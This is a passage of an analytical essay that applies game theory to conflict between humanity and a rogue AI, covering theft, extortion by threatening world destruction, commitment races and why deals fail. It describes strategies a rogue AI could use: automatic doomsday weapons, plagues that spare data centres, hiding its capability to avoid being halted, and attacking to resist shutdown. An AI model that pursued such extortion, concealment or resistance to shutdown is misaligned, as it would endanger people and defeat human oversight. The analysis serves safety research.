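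This is the part of Thompson's model that best fits a small rogue, but it has a gap. If humans lose 4 units to each theft and would lose 5 by punishing it, they never punish, and ten thefts would take 40 units from them. To prevent this, the majority would have to treat each theft as the first of many.

Thompson then considers a case where the AI is too strong to punish but humans can move to a rival AI's territory. For example, stealing everything might bring the AI 100 units now and 20 in each later period, because people would leave, while taking a moderate amount would bring it 60 every period. Moderation is then worth more if the AI values the next period more than half as much as the present one. The same calculation applies if people can't leave, because people who have lost everything have little reason to keep producing. An AI that has only one chance to steal may still pay in advance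 for goods that people would otherwise not make. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

All of this depends on the AI getting less from human property once it has driven the owners away. If it could run the mines itself and make 70 units a period, it would do better to steal, however patient it was. Thompson argues that even a superintelligence would leave some work to people because it would have better uses for its own computing. But the AI might need the land and energy that keep those people alive more than it needs their zinc. Mohseni similarly argues that human work has to be worth more to the AI than the resources people need. So Thompson's argument is reassuring only while the AI needs human producers, and it might not need them for long.

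### A threat to destroy everything

*The strategy-stealing assumption* includes a much harder case. Suppose 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. Christiano writes that the majority cannot copy this strategy, because it would lose 99 units if everything were destroyed, while the minority would lose only 1. He has no firm view on how serious the problem is but can imagine it being very serious. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the essay, pointed out that Taylor's proof doesn't cover such threats, because the players in her game divide a fixed total that nobody can destroy.

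The majority should accept the rogue's demand only if the rogue is likely enough to carry out its threat. If q is the probability that it will, refusing leaves the majority with 99 × (1 − q) units on average, and accepting leaves it with 50, so accepting is better once q exceeds 49.5%. If the rogue demanded only 10 units, accepting would be better once q exceeded about 9%, so a smaller demand can succeed with a much less credible threat.

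A paperclip maximiser that could keep its 1 unit after a refusal would only lose paperclips by destroying the world. Its threat is more believable if it expects humans to shut it down anyway, or if it would survive its own weapon, such as a plague that kills people but leaves data centres standing. It could also make the threat more believable by building a weapon that goes off automatically unless the majority meets its demand.

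AI may make such commitments easier. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, lists the ability to make credible commitments among the things advanced AI might change. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that devices for binding AI agents to cooperate could also help them threaten and extort.

Refusing the rogue's demand can work if the rogue knows about this policy before it makes the threat, because a rogue that wants resources then has no reason to build the weapon. Refusal also helps if there are several possible extortionists. A majority that gave half of everything to one rogue could face the same demand from another, and agreeing to both would leave it with a quarter.

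But refusal is also hard to make credible, because once the automatic weapon exists, the majority would rather have 50 units than none, and the rogue knows it. The majority would have to bind itself to refusing before the rogue commits, and the rogue would have the same reason to commit first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls this a commitment race, and if both sides manage to bind themselves, everything is lost.

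In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) studies a game in which incompatible commitments destroy whatever the two sides were dividing. When they bargain only once, the only commitment either side ever makes is to demand everything. When they bargain repeatedly and each agreement becomes the starting point for the next, patient players can settle into each demanding half almost all the time. This result is little help against a threat to destroy the world, because carrying out the threat would leave no next round.

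Refusing a rogue AI's demands is reasonable if the AI would lose something by carrying out its threat and knows in advance that the majority will refuse. Refusal does little against a rogue that would lose nothing, or that wants people dead anyway. The majority would then have to make the weapon less effective, for example with vaccines and shelters, or find the rogue before it could build the weapon.

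### Why a deal might fail

Fearon argues that rational opponents fight for essentially two reasons: they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they can't commit to a deal. A third possible reason is that some things, such as control over an AI's off switch, are hard to divide. Fearon doubts that this matters much, since opponents can compensate each other in other ways or draw lots, as mafia bosses have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that there are deals both sides would prefer to war even when the thing in dispute can't be divided.

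In the example above, only a large disagreement about the odds would prevent a deal. The majority, which puts the rogue's chance of winning at 10%, would concede up to 37% of output. The rogue would turn that down only if it thought its chance was above 53%. A disagreement that large is possible. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025), which considers AIs of roughly human-level power, argues that humans and AIs would be especially likely to disagree, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has ever fought such a war. A rogue could prove its strength by revealing its hidden copies and weapons, but that would make them easier to destroy.

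An AI that wanted to keep running would also have reason to appear weak. In Mohseni's model, if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every such AI, aligned or not, hides its capability as long as it doesn't lose too much by doing so.

The commitment problem is probably worse, because the rogue may be growing. Suppose it accepts a deal while it has 1% of all resources and later reaches 10%. Its chance of winning rises from 10% to 32%, and the least it will accept rises from 7% of output to 22%. It could promise now not to ask for more later, but nothing would hold it to that promise. The majority may then prefer to fight while the rogue is weak. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way. Mohseni recommends binding AIs to future terms while humans can still stop their development, because an AI could use any later increase in its power to negotiate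 weaker terms.

War can look attractive even if neither side is growing, because victory ends the need to arm. In a model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, two equal opponents either fight once, which eliminates the loser, or settle and have to arm again in the next period. If m = 1 and the next period matters as much as the present one, both prefer war when it would destroy less than 20% of the resources. Extending their formula to ten later periods raises this limit to about 31%, so a long future can make opponents more willing to fight, even though it usually helps people cooperate.

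The majority can't easily commit itself to a settlement either. Once a rogue AI had revealed where it was running in order to collect its share, a new government could switch it off. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* models this mutual distrust as a game in which humans either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either stays peaceful or attacks. Once the AI's incentive to attack passes a threshold, the only equilibrium is for humans to try to shut it down and for the AI to attack. A settlement could lower that incentive by rewarding the AI for staying peaceful, but only if the AI expected the rewards to continue.

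The two sides might not even be able to agree on limits to a war. Goldstein points out that human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians because both have them. An AI may have neither, so humans would have nothing equivalent to spare in return. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems physical territory, partly so that both sides would have something similar to protect.

There may be no deal worth making with a locust-like AI. Fearon's argument doesn't apply to a side that enjoys fighting for its own sake, and a locust would at least not mind the destruction, so it would want 10% of output instead of 7%. The majority could still give up that much, but it would also have to limit the locust's growth, or the deal would strengthen its opponent. A locust wants only growth, so it would have little reason to accept such a limit except to gain time.
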